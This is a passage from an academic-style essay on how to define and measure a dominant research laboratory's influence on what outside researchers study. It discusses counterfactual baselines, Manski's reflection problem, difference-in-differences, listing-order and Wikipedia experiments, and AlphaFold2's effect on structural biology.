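- Announcing a priority gives outsiders nothing to use, but it hints at where jobs and readers will be.
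- Abandoning a line of work may persuade some outsiders that it is finished and others that it is now free for them.
- Ceasing to publish takes away results and tools that outsiders had been building on.

Abandoning a line is the likeliest of these to produce movement in both directions, which totals would hide.

The set also needs a limit, because a rich enough laboratory could pay every outsider to change topic, and P would be close to 1. It seems sensible to include only what the laboratory could do lawfully and within its present budget, much as Hardt and colleagues excluded loss-making choices from their model of competing platforms. The set should include combinations of actions that the laboratory could carry out together, because a release with an announcement may have more effect than either alone, or less than the sum of their separate effects.

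A payoff predictor affects outsiders only through actions like these. If the set includes all of them, P is an upper bound on how far any forecast the laboratory might adopt could move the average outsider.

### Foresight, restraint and methods

Suppose cheaper computers are about to make topic A attractive, and 30 of the 50 researchers on B will move to A within three years whatever the laboratory does. The laboratory predicts this and publishes first, and all 30 cite its paper. The laboratory's effect at three years is zero, because the baseline already includes those 30 moves. If the paper made ten of them move early, the effect is 0.1 after one year and then fades.

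*Austinian model evaluation* (van Basshuysen, 2023) describes a similar case from public health. Modellers advise a government to pay people to get vaccinated, and vaccination reaches the target as predicted, but the policy made no difference because people would have come forward anyway to protect their families. In a second version, people do come for the money, because the payment has displaced their concern for their families. The modellers' explanation is then true as well, but the outcome is still the one that would have occurred without them. Surveys of researchers can mislead in the same way, since researchers may truthfully report that they switched because of the laboratory's paper even when another paper would have had the same effect a month later.

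A laboratory may have a tool that would move twenty people but choose not to release it. The tool has had no effect so far, but P is still at least 0.2 because P covers what the laboratory could do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that performative power can be used both to look ahead at what a firm could cause and to look back at the effect of what it did. For a laboratory, it is better to keep the two numbers separate and call only the first its power. However, if the default is to release everything, withholding the tool is itself an action with an effect of 0.2.

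The last case is a laboratory that changes how people work but not their topics. It releases a model, and 80 of the 100 researchers use it in place of their own methods to study what they were studying before. The effect is zero when measured by topic, but 0.8 if the data point is the share of work done with each method. A combined list, with an entry for each pairing of topic and method, would capture both kinds of change but need far more data. The distance measured with this list can never be smaller than the distance by topic or by method alone.

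### Citations, output share and concentration

These cases show how performative power differs from the figures people usually quote about dominant laboratories. The table applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to topics instead of firms. The field starts with 50 researchers on each topic, which gives an index of 5,000.

| What happens | Citations to the laboratory | Topic concentration afterwards | Effect on outsiders |
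|---|---|---|---|
| A release moves ten people from B to A | Some | 5,200 | 0.1 |
| A release moves ten people each way | Some | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Thirty people move to A, as they would have anyway | Many | 6,800 | 0 |
| The laboratory keeps its tool in a drawer | None | 5,000 | 0 so far, though P is at least 0.2 |
| Eighty people change method and keep their topic | Many | 5,000 | 0 by topic, 0.8 by method |

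Concentration rises most in the case where the laboratory made no difference. Concentration describes where a field has ended up but doesn't identify who or what moved it there.

A citation records that an author acknowledged earlier work, perhaps only as background or to disagree with it. Citations also don't count the people a laboratory drives away. The ten who leave A because the release made their own tools pointless may never cite the laboratory again, yet they account for half the effect in the second row.

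Output share counts what the laboratory produces itself, and it could be the same in all five rows. A group of six people with a popular free tool may have more power over outsiders than a company that has hundreds of researchers but publishes nothing useful to them. An index of concentration among laboratories has the same weakness, because it is built from output shares.

The familiar figures still have some use. They are easy to collect and available every year, whereas P depends on a counterfactual that nobody observes, and a laboratory's influence is hard to separate from causes that affect the whole field, including that laboratory. A laboratory that nobody cites and that has released nothing is unlikely to have a large effect.

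### Reach, acceptance and relevance

Van Basshuysen borrows the term "performative power" from Hardt and colleagues but redefines it as the capacity of a scientific *representation*, such as a prediction, model, theory or classification, to influence what it represents. If economists predict that shares in some industry will plunge, traders may sell and tell their clients, the news may spread, and a small drop may become a crash. In his account, the power belongs to the prediction itself, and each copy or retelling adds to that power.

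Van Basshuysen names three conditions for a prediction to have an effect. It must reach people, they must accept it, and it must be relevant to what they do. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has no effect if the people who hear it believe it but would never buy cryptocurrency. The first two conditions come from Morgenstern, and van Basshuysen added the third.

He proposes measuring the power of a representation by estimating how far it moves outcomes from a baseline in which nobody issued it. He illustrates this by plotting the actual risk of a recession against every risk that a forecaster might announce, then taking the total area between that curve and the baseline. This can rank forecasters differently from a measure based on the largest effect. Suppose the risk without any forecast is 30%. One institute's forecasts add 10 percentage points to it, whatever figure the institute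 announces. Another institute's forecasts have no effect unless it announces a risk above 90%, which starts a panic and adds 60 points. The first institute scores 10 and the second 6 when effects are averaged over all possible announcements, but they score 10 and 60 when only the largest effect counts.

This account needs two changes to fit a laboratory's effect on other researchers. First, it has to assign power to the laboratory rather than to a single representation. A laboratory issues many representations, and some of its strongest actions, such as hiring or giving away software, don't represent anything. Its power has to cover everything it could issue or do, so it is at least as great as that of its most powerful single action. Second, acceptance has to include adopting a tool as well as believing a claim. Suppose that of 100 outsiders, 80 hear of a new tool, 40 think it works, and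 ten have the computers and skills to build on it. If those ten change topic, the effect is 0.1, and the laboratory could raise it more by making the tool run on cheap machines than by advertising it.

The other change concerns what the influence acts on. Van Basshuysen is interested in effects on the subject studied, which for a paper on robot grasping is robots. If the paper leads ten people to change topic, that does not make robots grasp any better. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, has useful names for this difference. A claim is *generically* performative if spreading it has any effect on the world, and *reflexively* performative if it affects the thing it is about in a way that bears on whether it is true. Ortmann adds that classifying a case requires first settling what the claim refers to.

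By that test, the grasping paper is merely generically performative when it redirects researchers. But the laboratory chose to work on grasping because of a forecast about which research would succeed, and ten more people working on the topic may change which research succeeds. These ten researchers' moves are a generic effect of the paper and can also be a reflexive effect of the forecast. P includes them either way. They also disturb the laboratory's payoff predictor only if they alter the results it learns from.

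### Whether influence does harm

Van Basshuysen argues that no level of performative power is too high in itself, since a good result should spread widely and change what people do. Power becomes a problem when a representation has more of it than its epistemic merit (its value as a source of knowledge) warrants. He calls it a *monopoly* when a single flawed representation has great power, and a *tyranny of the majority* when many similar flawed ones have it jointly.

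Van Basshuysen's main example is the 2010 claim by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that public debt above 90% of GDP goes with negative growth. Politicians in many countries cited it to defend austerity. In 2013, Thomas Herndon and two co-authors reported a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method. Van Basshuysen counts the case as a monopoly if the finding helped bring about austerity, and perhaps also as a tyranny, since several other studies had seemed to confirm it.

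In the unusual sense of "monopolist" used here, a laboratory whose excellent tool moves half a field is not one, even if it has no competitor, while a small group with a catchy mistake may be. Measuring laboratories one at a time could also miss a tyranny of the majority. Ten laboratories that all favour simulation may each have little power, and only a P calculated for the ten acting together would show their combined power.

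Reducing P is therefore the wrong aim. If many forecasters wrongly play down a danger, people carry on as before, and a dissenting forecast that reaches them will change their behaviour more. So breaking up a concentration of power can increase performative effects, and van Basshuysen thinks this increase may be welcome.

*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) traces a dispute over models that influence behaviour to a 2021 argument about COVID-19 models. Van Basshuysen and three colleagues had suggested that a model which predicted badly might still deserve credit if it led people to act in ways that limited the epidemic. They wanted this judged only afterwards, and warned against building models to produce such effects. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard took a much stricter view, replying in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". They argued that people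 need models to weigh a policy's drawbacks against its benefits. A modeller who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten them has, on this view, already decided that the benefits are greater, on behalf of people who may reasonably disagree.

In his 2023 paper, van Basshuysen answers that the real fault in such cases is deception. A government compares policies before the chosen one has had any effect, so the comparison can still be impartial. People who respond directly to a model can also make accurate estimates. Someone who hears that few people are vaccinated may correctly judge the risk to be high and get vaccinated, while someone who decides later, when most people are protected, may correctly judge it to be low. Exaggerating the risk would be wrong, but most purposes, including prediction, can be pursued dishonestly. The later paper adds that flawed representations with too much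 power can distort the weighing of costs and benefits even if nobody intends to deceive.

This reply is convincing about deception but weaker for a laboratory that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. The argument about timing requires that the effects have not begun when someone weighs the options, but a funder who compares simulation with demonstrations today is looking at a track record that the laboratory's earlier choice helped shape. Researchers who then pick simulation may be judging correctly, because simulation now has the better tools. The field may still have missed something better, without anyone having been misled.

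A dominant laboratory also cannot easily leave its influence to be judged afterwards. Ortmann objects to that part of the 2021 proposal because scientists who expect their work to change behaviour cannot pretend otherwise. The same objection applies to a laboratory that has watched others follow its last three releases and is preparing a fourth.

Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for the quality of what they publish and for harmful effects they could foresee. He spreads responsibility for how much power that work gains across universities, journals, the press and political institutions, partly because individual scientists can't control how widely it circulates. That reason applies less to a large laboratory, which decides what to release, when, and with how much publicity. He also cites the economist Diane Coyle's observation that confident, extreme statements attract more public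 attention than careful ones. A laboratory that announces a priority in such terms has some responsibility for the attention it gets.

### Judging merit apart from influence

All of this depends on judging how much influence a piece of work deserves. Van Basshuysen acknowledges that he has no practical test for this, and that philosophers disagree about what makes a representation good when it changes the thing it represents.

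One candidate measure is how closely a forecast agrees with what happens after publication. He uses it as an illustration, while granting that a forecast may be right only because it shaped the outcome. In an extreme case of the model of directions A and B, A has no built-in advantage and the field responds to forecasts one for one, so μ is 0 and ε is 1. A then succeeds at whatever rate the laboratory forecasts, whether 60% or 80%, so every forecast comes true without containing any knowledge about A.

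Citations and benchmark scores, which payoff predictors learn from, have a milder form of the same problem. People who judge merit by them will tend to conclude that powerful work deserved its power, which would make monopolies in van Basshuysen's sense very hard to detect.

Herndon and his co-authors found Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error by checking the calculation itself, and that check didn't depend on how many governments had cited the result. Repeating an experiment, or comparing two methods after tuning each the same amount, is similarly independent of influence. Such checks work for results but much less well for the choice of a research direction, as in the robotics example, where demonstrations never got the same support.

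Van Basshuysen looks to the philosopher Helen Longino's idea of "tempered equality" for a starting point. Longino accepts that people may differ in ability and training and that their views need not carry equal weight, but holds that social position and economic power should not decide whose views others take seriously. Van Basshuysen rejects strict equality because scientists sometimes have good reason to agree, as they do about human-caused global warming. The principle is hard to apply to a large laboratory because its money buys influence through publicity, but also pays for the computers, engineers and larger experiments that make its research better and therefore more influential. Reviewers who don't know where a paper came from can judge it without regard to the laboratory's name, but they can't tell what a poorer group would have found with the same equipment.

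## Telling a laboratory's influence from common causes

An estimate of a laboratory's performative power compares what outside researchers did with what they would have done if the laboratory had kept to its default course. We can observe only what they did, so people tend to infer influence from the order of events. For example, a laboratory releases a simulator, and over the next two years outsiders write many more papers about simulation. Influence would produce that sequence, but so would several other causes.

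Computing may have become cheaper, making simulation more attractive to everyone, so that the laboratory and the outsiders turn to it for the same reason. Or the idea may have been within reach of many people who had read the same earlier work, as natural selection was for both Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace in the 1850s. In that case, outsiders would soon have found it without the laboratory.

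The laboratory may also have chosen simulation because it expected the topic to grow. This possibility is the most awkward because a payoff predictor is meant to find such topics. The better a laboratory forecasts, the more often its choices come just before a rise, including rises to which it contributed nothing, so a perfect forecaster would appear to lead its field everywhere even if it had no influence.

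### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), asked when data on a group's behaviour can show that the group's average influences its members. He called this the *reflection problem* and explained the name in a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but knows nothing about optics, can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Watching for longer doesn't help, because every new movement fits all three explanations.

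Suppose a doctoral student takes up simulation in a department where many others have done so. The student may be copying them, which Manski calls an *endogenous effect*. The student may instead be responding to what the colleagues are like, such as how many trained as physicists, which is an *exogenous effect*. Or the department may have bought a computer cluster that makes simulation easy for everyone, which is a *correlated effect*. The distinction matters because only copying passes a change on from one person to the next.

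Manski (1991) had set out the algebra in an earlier version of the paper. In a simplified form, where everyone in a group has the same computers, it is

y = βm + γz.

Here y is the expected share of a researcher's work in that group that goes to simulation, and m is the group's average share. The number z is 1 if the group has cheap computing and 0 if it doesn't. The direct effect of cheap computing is γ, and β is the strength of copying. Since y averages to m across the group, the equation gives m = γz/(1 − β).

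Suppose that groups with cheap computing do 10 percentage points more simulation than groups without it. Then γ/(1 − β) is 10 points, where γ is the direct effect of cheap computing and β is the strength of copying. The direct effect could be 10 points with no copying, 5 points with β at 0.5, or 2 points with β at 0.8. Studying more groups would make the 10-point estimate more precise, but it would not distinguish these cases.

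Manski proved that β also cannot be estimated when the direct causes have the same average in every group. To estimate it, the traits that define the groups must be related to the traits that affect behaviour directly, but not too closely. The investigator must also know in advance whom each person follows, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. These conditions are hard to meet when studying a laboratory, because its readers may never cite it.

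In the example of directions A and B, the stable predictor, μ/(1 − ε), also divides by one minus the response. At that predictor, A succeeds 75% of the time if the field responds to forecasts and μ and ε are both 0.2, but also if the field ignores forecasts and A's built-in advantage is 0.25. Once retraining has settled, the laboratory cannot tell from new data which of these fields it is working in. A's success rate rose with the forecast in earlier rounds, which is some evidence that the field responds to forecasts, but cheaper computers could also have caused the rise.

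A very large dataset does not remove the difficulty. In *The Murmuration of Scientists*, Kim and Ahn (2025) placed 1,024,539 authors in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together and tracked how they moved between five-year periods. They measured how far each author's earlier movement had differed from that of the 14 others with the most similar work, then checked whether the author's next change of direction closed that gap. The match averaged 0.753, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, and authors seemed to follow prominent peers more closely than obscure ones.

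People with the most similar work are also the most likely to respond to the same news, so even a perfect match would not show influence. In addition, both quantities behind the 0.753 match subtract the author's own earlier movement, which makes them similar even for an author who ignores everyone. If all authors moved at random, the match would still be about 0.7. Kim and Ahn's benchmark substitutes a random author's earlier movement, which removes the shared part, so it cannot reveal this problem. Their predictions of where authors would move in 2014–2018 are a fairer test, and the match with where authors actually moved was about 0.32.

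### Why publishing first settles little

Dates seem to offer a way to tell a laboratory's influence from common causes, since causes come before their effects. An investigator could find out who wrote the first paper on each topic, or test whether a laboratory's topics in one year predict outsiders' topics in the next.

Suppose the price of chips falls in January. The laboratory can move forty people at once and publishes in June. University groups have to win grants first, so they publish a year later. The laboratory is first on every topic that cheap chips made possible, and its papers predict the university groups' papers very well. But its lead reflects only its speed, since no outsider changed course because of the laboratory.

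A laboratory can also move a field on a topic where it arrived late. A small group may write the first paper and attract three followers, after which the laboratory releases a free tool that attracts thirty. Counting first papers would credit the small group. A laboratory can even influence papers that appear before its own. If it advertises jobs in a new area two years before publishing there, outsiders who respond to the advertisements may publish first and appear to have led.

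Dates are still useful for ruling influence out. A release cannot have caused work that outsiders finished before they had any hint of it.

### An event study

An *event study* compares an outcome before and after a dated event. In an invented example, a laboratory releases a tool when the tool's topic accounts for 4% of papers written outside the laboratory. Three years later, the share is 10%. The investigator then finds comparison topics that also had a 4% share at the release and had been growing at the same rate. Their average share rose to 7% over the same three years.

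| | Share before | Share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with the release | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Comparison topics | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
| Difference | 0 | 3 points | 3 points |

The estimated effect is (10 − 4) − (7 − 4), or 3 percentage points. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. It removes the effect of anything that raised all the topics equally, such as a general fall in the price of computing. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the release the topic would have risen by 3 points, as the comparison topics did.

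If this topic's share of outsiders' work rises by 3 percentage points, the share of everything else falls by 3 points, which is a total variation distance of 0.03. So if the estimate is right, and papers are a fair guide to how outsiders divide their work, P is at least 0.03. It could be much higher, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in the shares and another action might have shifted more work. Testing several actions would give several lower bounds, of which the highest is the most informative. But the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, because estimates that err upward are more likely to come out highest, so someone should repeat that test before relying on it.

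An estimate that is biased upwards is not a lower bound at all. Several things could bias this one.

- **Foresight.** The laboratory may have chosen the topic because it foresaw a faster rise. Equal growth before the release doesn't rule this out, since a good forecaster sees things that past growth doesn't yet show. The estimate would be too high.
- **An uneven shock.** Cheaper computing may help simulation more than it helps the comparison topics. Again, the estimate would be too high.
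- **Early news.** Outsiders who heard about the release in advance may have moved before it, so that part of the effect is already in the 4%. The estimate would be too low.
- **Relabelling.** Authors may put a fashionable name on work they would have done anyway, which makes it too high.
- **Effects on the comparison topics.** If the tool helps people there too, the estimate is too low. If it draws people away from them, it is too high.

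An investigator who picks the comparison topics after seeing how they turned out can push the result either way.

Manski recommends starting with what the data show under the weakest assumptions and reporting a range. Suppose nobody can defend exactly 7% as the share the topic would have reached without the release, but most people accept a figure between 5% and 9%. The effect is then between 1 and 5 points. If the defensible range runs up to 11%, the release may even have reduced the topic's share. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

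Better evidence would come from an action whose timing or target was unrelated to a topic's prospects. A surprise release may come close, and researchers have used AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a natural experiment of this kind. Others have studied smaller actions, decided by chance, that affected researchers.

### The order of a list

Many researchers find new papers through lists, and a paper's place on a list can affect how many people read it without changing its content. Discrete display design uses the same idea, with a platform swapping two neighbouring items.

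The preprint server arXiv announces new papers every day in order of submission. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list received about twice as many citations as papers further down. But authors who think highly of a paper can time its submission to get the top place. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated these authors from those who landed there by accident. The median citation count for astrophysics papers in first place was 83% higher overall, but 44% higher for those there by accident. An investigator who attributed the whole difference to position would have estimated nearly twice the real effect, just as an event study overestimates a laboratory's influence when the laboratory foresees where the field is going.

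*Last but not Least* (2010) adds that papers near the end of the daily list also gained readers and citations. One of the server's web pages shows the list in reverse order, so these papers appear near the top there. This result makes it less likely that the early places simply attract better papers.

The best evidence on listing order comes from economics. Every Monday the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied 2,110 papers from 104 of these emails. A paper's place in the list depended on when staff finished checking it, which authors could not predict, although the order was not randomised. Papers that had waited longer tended to come higher, so Feenberg and colleagues adjusted for the delay. They found no sign that first place went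 to authors with better records.

The first paper listed in each email got 33% more views and 29% more downloads than the others in the same email. Among 2,018 papers from 2012 and 2013, the first paper in each email also got 27% more citations, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to a gain of about 50%. The effect on views was only slightly weaker among subscribers with university addresses, so casual readers don't explain it. It was larger in emails that listed more than 20 papers, which fits the idea that busy people skim the top. In September 2015 the NBER began to randomise the order separately for each email it sent.

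The action here is giving one paper more prominence than others, similar to a laboratory putting one result at the top of its newsletter and another further down. The size of the effect may differ for a laboratory, because people who follow a famous one closely may read everything it publishes, while a press campaign reaches people no mailing list does. The 27% is also not an estimate of P as the previous section defined it, because a reader who cites the first paper in place of another on the same topic has not changed topic.

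The result matters more directly to payoff predictors that learn from citations. The average paper in the study had between 13 and 14 citations, so first place added three or four more, for reasons unrelated to the work. Some of what such a predictor scores as promise may therefore be prominence, and a large laboratory can give its papers a lot of prominence.

### New articles on Wikipedia

An experiment that changes what researchers can read comes closer to what a laboratory does when it publishes than one that changes only where they see it. Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran such an experiment in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on topics from graduate chemistry courses that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The uploaded articles, or the longer pages that Wikipedia's editors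 merged them into, averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

Scientists rarely cite an encyclopedia, so Thompson and Hanley measured influence through vocabulary. They scored how closely the wording of each new article resembled that of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, giving more weight to rare words. A score of 100% would mean the same mix of words, and the average before the experiment was about 1.5%. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from the six months starting three months after it.

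The resemblance fell by 0.026 percentage points for the articles the researchers held back, because chemists' interests were drifting elsewhere. It rose slightly for the articles they uploaded. The effect of uploading is the difference between the two changes, 0.033 percentage points.

Comparing only before and after would have shown a rise of less than 0.01 points for the uploaded articles and missed most of the effect. In the invented event study, the same comparison gave 6 points instead of 3. Omitting the baseline can therefore hide influence as easily as exaggerate it. Thompson and Hanley also examined about 18,000 chemistry articles that other people had added to Wikipedia. There too, the journals' wording later became more similar to that of the new articles, but they point out that a breakthrough could have prompted both the encyclopedia article and the later research, an explanation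 that only the experiment rules out.

Thompson and Hanley estimate that an effect of 0.033 points means each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They assume that the effect falls on the most similar 4% of papers, which gives 41 papers from the publisher Elsevier, and then scale up for other publishers. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it may be well off. The experiment has 850,604 article-paper pairs, but it randomised articles, and there were only 43 of them. A second round with 45 articles on econometrics attracted less than a thirtieth as many views per article and was too weak to show anything.

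This experiment measures the effect of giving away a clear summary of what specialists already know, as a laboratory does when it publishes a tutorial or good documentation. A new result or a working tool could have a much larger effect, since it gives people something they did not have before.

New wording doesn't have to mean a new topic, either. The effect was largest in introductions and less than half as large in methods sections. Chemists may have changed how they described their work more than what they did in the laboratory. Or the study may have ended too early to detect a larger effect, since papers published within nine months of the upload often report experiments designed before it. The trial shows that freely available text can alter what scientists write, but it doesn't establish how many of them changed what they studied.

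### When a leading scientist dies

A laboratory can also influence a field by staying in it. If its presence discourages other people, the influence will show only when the laboratory leaves. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the closest thing to such a departure that happens by chance, the death of a leading scientist. From a list of 12,935 eminent life scientists, they found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

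Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life and used a search tool to collect the papers closest to it in subject, whoever had written them. They treated each collection as a subfield. Most subfields were small, with an average of about 76 papers by the year of the death. Azoulay and colleagues compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a leader with 31,142 built the same way around similar scientists who were still alive, leaving out the leaders' own papers.

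After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by 5.2%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The affected subfields and the comparison subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths. Outsiders' papers also increased when the death was sudden, so it is unlikely that dying scientists had arranged the increase.

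The change in the total understates how much activity shifted, because the fall among collaborators offsets part of the rise among non-collaborators. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers. For every 100 papers, a 20.7% fall among collaborators removes about two, and an 8.6% rise among non-collaborators adds between seven and eight. The net gain is about five papers, but the fall and the rise together amount to about ten.

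Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their papers drew on newer work from elsewhere, and growth was steepest among the most cited papers, with those in the top 1% for citations rising by 38%. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the leaders had been keeping people out and found few. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that awards grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and three had edited a journal. They think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In support of this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% where the dead scientist had been in the more cited half, and by about 4% in the other half. They note that such comparisons show only correlations, because the more famous leaders were not randomly assigned to subfields.

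The action in this study is the removal of a leader by death, and the closest thing a laboratory can do is abandon a line of work. Outsiders may take a laboratory's decision to drop a topic as a sign that the topic has failed, which they would not infer from a death. A company can also reassign the whole team in a week, whereas a dead scientist's collaborators keep their grants and often defend the old approach. Because disappearing is not one of a laboratory's options, the 8.6% is not strictly a lower bound on any laboratory's P.

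Azoulay and colleagues confine their conclusions to academic life science. They expect the rules for access to favour insiders where research needs costly equipment, and they leave open whether anything similar happens in industry. Both reservations apply to a dominant AI or robotics laboratory.

### When researchers copy one another

All these estimates depend on the no-interference assumption, applied either to people or to whole topics. Researchers violate it when they copy colleagues or avoid topics that have become crowded.

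Suppose a laboratory gives a random half of a field early access to a tool, and access alone moves 10 percentage points of a researcher's work to the tool's topic. Researchers also respond to the field's average. If they copy it, each adds half a point for every point the average rises, so β is 0.5. If they avoid it, each subtracts a quarter of a point for every point the average rises, so β is −0.25. The table shows how many points of work move to the topic.

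| Response to colleagues | With early access | Without access | Difference | If everyone gets the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copying | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Avoidance | 9 | −1 | 10 | 8 |

The experimental estimate is 10 points in every row. Copying raises both halves of the field equally, so its effect cancels when the investigator subtracts one half from the other. But when β = 0.5, a full release would move the field by 20 points, because the direct effect of 10 is divided by 1 − β, as in Manski's model. P measures what people do after everyone has reacted to everyone else, so the last column shows the relevant effect. The experiment therefore understates the effect of a release when researchers copy one another and overstates it when they avoid one another.

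One remedy is to compare whole topics instead of individuals. Copying within a topic then counts as part of the effect, as it should. The Wikipedia trial and the study of early deaths both compare topics, although the Wikipedia trial's nine months gave chemists little time to copy one another.

Researchers can still move between the topics under comparison. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not publish more overall, so their extra papers in the dead scientist's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. If they would have written those papers in the comparison subfields, the comparison overstates the effect of the death. But there were tens of thousands of comparison subfields, few of which overlapped with the dead scientists' subfields, so each can have lost very little work.

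An event study with a handful of comparison topics has no such protection. In the earlier example, those topics rose to 7%. If they would have reached 7.5% without the release but lost half a point to the topic where it happened, the true effect is 2.5 points and the estimate of 3 is too high. If they would have reached only 6% but gained a point because researchers there copied their neighbours' use of the new tool, the true effect is 4 points and the estimate is too low. An investigator can reduce both errors by choosing more distant comparison topics, where fewer researchers would move or copy. But those topics also have less in common with the one under study, so they are a worse guide to the effect cheaper computers would have had on it without the release.

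## What AlphaFold and Kinect did to the fields around them

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have usually had to find the shape by experiment, for example by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. Finding one structure can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It also released about 365,000 predicted structures that anyone could download. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins.

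Nobody has measured a laboratory's performative power, but economists have studied AlphaFold's release closely, and it is the closest we have to a measured case of one laboratory moving a field. AlphaFold's accuracy came as a surprise, as Hill and Stein (2026) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, so few biologists are likely to have planned for it. Every two years, research groups compete to predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Through 2016, the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level that the judges treat as equal to an experiment.

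AlphaFold2's free predictions added little for the small minority of proteins with a measured structure and a lot for the rest, provided the prediction was good. AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, so researchers can tell which ones are good enough to use. A study of AlphaFold2's effect can therefore compare proteins with and without a measured structure, and proteins with high- and low-confidence predictions. DeepMind also predicted structures for nearly every known protein within a year, so it did not single out the ones that were about to become popular. This largely removes the bias from foresight that affects most event studies.

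### Experimenters carried on while other biologists moved

Laboratories kept depositing protein structures at nearly the same rate after AlphaFold2's release, even though accurate predictions might have put experimenters out of work. Hill and Stein found this by counting 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Experimenters were not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. They also did not shift much toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, as the average confidence score for the proteins they measured fell by only one point out of 100. But Hill and Stein cite work by Jerry Qian, who found that within narrow classes of protein, experimenters moved away from those with very confident predictions.

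Their methods changed much more. Researchers can interpret X-ray data more easily if they start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before the release, just under half of the X-ray structures with no known relative used this technique, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the starting models that researchers reported for proteins without a close relative were AlphaFold predictions. A measure of performative power has to track methods, not just topics, to detect this change.

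Many more biologists use protein structures than measure them. To study these users, Hill and Stein compared 502,791 proteins that had no measured structure before the release with 43,855 that did. They used a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it, and left out papers that report structures. The number of papers about the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the number about the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the rise was 35% to 40%.

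The rise is only relative. The number of recorded papers fell for both groups of proteins, probably in part because curators take years to add new work, and the comparison assumes that this delay affects both groups equally. Citations are some evidence that AlphaFold2 caused the rise. In 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, although only about 2% of all the papers cited it.

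Early drug research did not shift in the same way. Hill and Stein found no relative increase in published tests of whether small molecules bind to unsolved proteins, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a fifth or a rise of a third. They suggest that drug researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before its shape is much use to them.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached a similar result with different data. They used a language model to pick out 248,191 biomedical papers that draw on structural knowledge, and checked which genes these papers discuss. The share about genes with no measured structure had been falling for years and began to rise after 2021. By 2025 it was 5.22 percentage points higher than they would expect from papers that mention genes but don't use structures. Attention to understudied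 human genes was also about three points above its earlier trend.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and that other AI systems for proteins appeared in the same years. Reopening should have affected both kinds of paper, so it does not convincingly explain the shift. The other AI systems make it harder to credit the whole shift to DeepMind.

### What adopters did

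A different approach is to follow the people who took up the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tracked researchers before and after they first cited AlphaFold2, or work that builds on it, and compared them with structural biologists who had cited neither, matched on location, discipline and publication record. They then ran the same comparison for researchers who had taken up three other kinds of prominent advance from the period: AI methods, protein-prediction methods that do not use AI, and other new methods in structural biology.

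Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 deposited structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline group. They published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories published 5.1% more. They also deposited structures at higher rates than the three other groups on almost every measure, which suggests that the increase isn't just an effect of adopting a fashionable method. The evidence for a citation effect specific to AlphaFold2 is weaker. Researchers with links to AlphaFold2 gained 8.1% more citations, but those who took up other AI or protein-prediction methods also gained citations in most cases.

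The 45% differs from Hill and Stein's flat total partly because adopters produce only part of that total. By Sun and colleagues' count, papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for about a fifth of new structures in 2024. Selection is another reason. People tend to cite a tool when they have a project that needs it, so a run of new structures may follow the first citation even if the tool contributed little. Matching on past records cannot remove this bias, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that adopters may have been more innovative or better funded. Innovation Growth Lab, which published *AI in Science*, received support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept full control of the methods and the report.

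The bigger difficulty for measuring performative power is that a gain among adopters leaves out everyone who changed their research direction without citing AlphaFold2, so it is not an average over the field.

### How the release changed the experiments

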